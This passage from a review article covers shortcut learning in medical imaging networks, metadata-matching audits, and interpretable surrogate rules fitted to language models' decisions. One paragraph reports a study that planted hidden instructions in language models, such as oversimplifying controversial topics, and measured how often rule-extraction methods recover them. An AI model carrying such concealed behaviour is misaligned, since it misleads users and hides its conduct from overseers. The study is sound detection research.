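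The researchers checked that by matching. Suppose a network recognises only which of two scanners took an image. The emergency scanner has 1,000 images with 100 fractures, and the outpatient scanner has 1,000 images with 10. If the network ranks every emergency image above every outpatient image, its AUC for fractures is 0.72. If the auditor compares each fracture only with a healthy hip from the same scanner, the AUC falls to 0.5.

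Badgeley and colleagues did this with many variables at once. For each of the 207 test images with a fracture, they picked the most similar case without one.

| Cases without a fracture | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

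The last figure has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. If it had detected broken bone, it should still have ranked fractures above non-fractures. As the third row shows, an auditor with data on only age and sex would have seen the AUC barely change and wrongly concluded that the model was sound.

An auditor could instead fit a readable model, called a surrogate, to predict the network's scores from the metadata, and calculate how much of the variation in scores it explains. Without matching, the result is harder to interpret, because even a perfect fracture detector would give higher scores to priority cases if those patients had more fractures.

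The finding doesn't apply to every fracture network. Badgeley and colleagues also tested a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model first located the hip joint and then examined it at much higher resolution, and it had learned from more fractures. The test was weaker because the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on, but hospital routines alone are unlikely to produce an AUC of 0.99. At Mount Sinai, the image and all the metadata together reached only 0.91.

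An image model's reliance on metadata does some harm even when the metadata are informative. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen, and then reads an image score that already reflects the fall, counts the same evidence twice. The researchers simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

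### How a hospital leaves its mark on an X-ray

An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), shows how such signals get into a network. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from both places combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set, so much of the network's apparent skill probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

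A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

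The researchers then varied the pneumonia rates on purpose. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall rate at 5%, and tested each network on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
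| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network that scored highest at its own hospitals scored lowest in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by nearly 0.1. Even so, all four unbalanced networks scored significantly lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals.

Testing a network at other hospitals exposes a signal that is peculiar to one hospital but can miss a signal that hospitals share, as with asthma. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube and then miss collapsed lungs in new patients, who don't have a tube yet.

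### What newer audits of metadata have found

These two studies used small networks by today's standards, but the problem persists. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews later cases in which classifiers looking for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans exploited signs of sex and race that people can't see. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that large pretrained imaging models can also carry substantial traces of how an image was made.

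Researchers now distinguish more carefully between information that a network contains and information that it uses. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) notes that a network must contain information to use it as a shortcut, but that containing it doesn't prove the network uses it. The paper's method compares two sets of weights applied to the same internal features. One set produces the diagnosis, and the other is trained to predict something else, such as which scanner was used. If the two sets are similar, the diagnosis probably uses information about the scanner.

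Drenkow and colleagues audit the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic network. They score each recorded attribute on utility and detectability. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the diagnosis, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Detectability measures how well a separate model can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. The table gives some of their results for 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

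| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Each image's original height was easy to recover, even though the researchers had resized every image to the same size. The height probably stands in for the camera or the clinic. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the two strongest candidates. The method also works on text. In two of three tasks on stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex.

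The researchers estimate that a network that fully exploited a shortcut as useful as the strongest ones in the skin data could lose about 0.2 of AUC if the association reversed. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show what any particular network has learned. Mutual information also doesn't show whether an association is positive or negative. It would show that asthma is related to death from pneumonia, but an auditor would still need a readable model to see that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

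Drenkow and colleagues leave it to experts to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw, since it may be medically relevant. Making a network ignore an attribute can also discard useful information. For example, if a hospital uses a certain scanner for its sickest patients, a network forced to ignore all traces of the scanner could lose real signs of severity.

All these audits depend on what somebody recorded. At Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The researchers had to look through the images to notice that the emergency department's were stored with black and white reversed. Public data are often incomplete too. In 2019, Badgeley and colleagues complained that the largest public radiology datasets lacked scanner details. *Meta-CLIP* (2026) uses such details from one large chest X-ray collection, but finds that the available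 fields still differ between public datasets.

### Labelling concepts first

When the records lack the facts an auditor needs, people or another model can label what each case contains. The auditor then fits rules or a linear model to those labels. A concept bottleneck model builds this step into the network. One part predicts named concepts, such as "break in the bone surface", from an X-ray, and a simple final part predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. A doctor can read the final part like any logistic regression.

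It is hard to know whether a concept score means what its name suggests. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that learned concepts can drift from their intended meaning and leak information about the answer. For example, a network might give "break in the bone surface" a slightly higher score whenever it recognises the emergency scanner. The final rule would look sensible but still depend on the scanner.

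For text, the rules can be in ordinary language. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a method that learns a set of such rules, which a language model applies to each document. An expert can review the rules but still can't see how the language model decides whether a document meets one.

### Rules fitted to language models' decisions

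Only a few studies have fitted readable models to language models' decisions, and those described below did not set out to find a dangerous medical association like the asthma rule. The closest to medicine is by Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. They had a language model draft clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited about half of the remaining 50. Labels record whether each option promotes (+1), violates (−1) or is neutral (0) towards four values: autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each tested language model's choices:

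log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ w_v × (label of option 1 − label of option 2)

The sum runs over the four values, and w_v is the weight on value v. Suppose option 1 is to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, option 2 is neutral on both, and no other value is at stake. Weights of 1.0 for beneficence and 0.4 for autonomy then give log-odds of 0.6, or a 65% chance of choosing the hold.

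Four of the 12 language models gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for a panel of 25 physicians. The same four models remained among the furthest from the physicians under most of the checks, but the rankings of values changed easily. When eight physicians relabelled the dilemmas, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for just two of the 12 models. Chandak and colleagues therefore trust the comparison with physicians more than the rankings.

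*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) fits a surrogate with a single number. It asks a language model how likely a patient is to need emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient there. It then finds the relative weight on missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals that best explains the decisions. If a missed emergency counts as 30 times as bad, the model should refer anyone with a probability above 1/31, or about 3%. This separates how the model weighs the two errors from its risk estimates, but the method takes those estimates as given, so it would not reveal an association in them like the one with asthma.

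Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extracted rules from two language models that screen text for harmful content. Another language model proposes concepts to explain each decision, and a check discards any concept that the words influencing the decision do not support. In one example, a screening model wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, and the explanation was that it flagged the question because it mentioned cutting off heads, despite the cooking context. The method then merges many explanations into general rules.

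Fidelity ranged from 57% to 98% over seven datasets. It was highest on collections of harmful requests, where a rule that called everything harmful would also do well. In a test with 18 of the researchers' colleagues, people could hardly predict what the screening model would do. Those who saw the new rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw simpler word-based rules.

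Planted behaviours give a clearer measure of success. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, gave language models hidden instructions such as "if a topic is controversial, oversimplify it". The same models scored each topic on 11 properties, such as controversy and technical difficulty, which turned the text into a table. RuleFit, the weighted-rule method described earlier, ranked a correct rule first about 31% of the time, and a modified version did so 57% of the time. Both did worse when the instruction combined several conditions. These rates are far below the 96% in the stroke study, where the inputs were named variables from the start, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

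Hidden instructions are also easier to plant than learned habits. *Pando* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, in which researchers train language models to follow known decision trees and then try to recover the trees.

### Rules fitted to a language model's internal features

Gao and colleagues studied small language models trained to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. Their method translates the model's internal activity at each word into the vocabulary words it most resembles. It keeps the words whose presence differs most between the model's two answers, then fits a logistic regression that uses them as variables to predict the model's answer. Across six tasks, one variable reproduced 76.7% of the model's decisions on average, and 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. Using 16 words from the text itself instead reproduced about 72%. Results by task ranged from 98.3% for spam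 to 75.0% for sarcasm.

In about 90% of cases where a variable was active, the word it looks like was not in the text. For example, the variable "amazing" became active at the word "soooo" in a negative film comment. An auditor should therefore read a rule that mentions "amazing" as describing an internal signal whose meaning someone still has to work out.

The rules were also least reliable on the cases the classifier got wrong, which matter most in an audit. They reproduced the classifier's answer on only 66.2% of 281 such test cases. When the researchers refitted the same variables to the correct labels instead of the classifier's answers, the resulting model matched the classifier on these cases almost as often (63.7%). The original rules had therefore captured little about the classifier's mistakes that a model of the correct labels would have missed.
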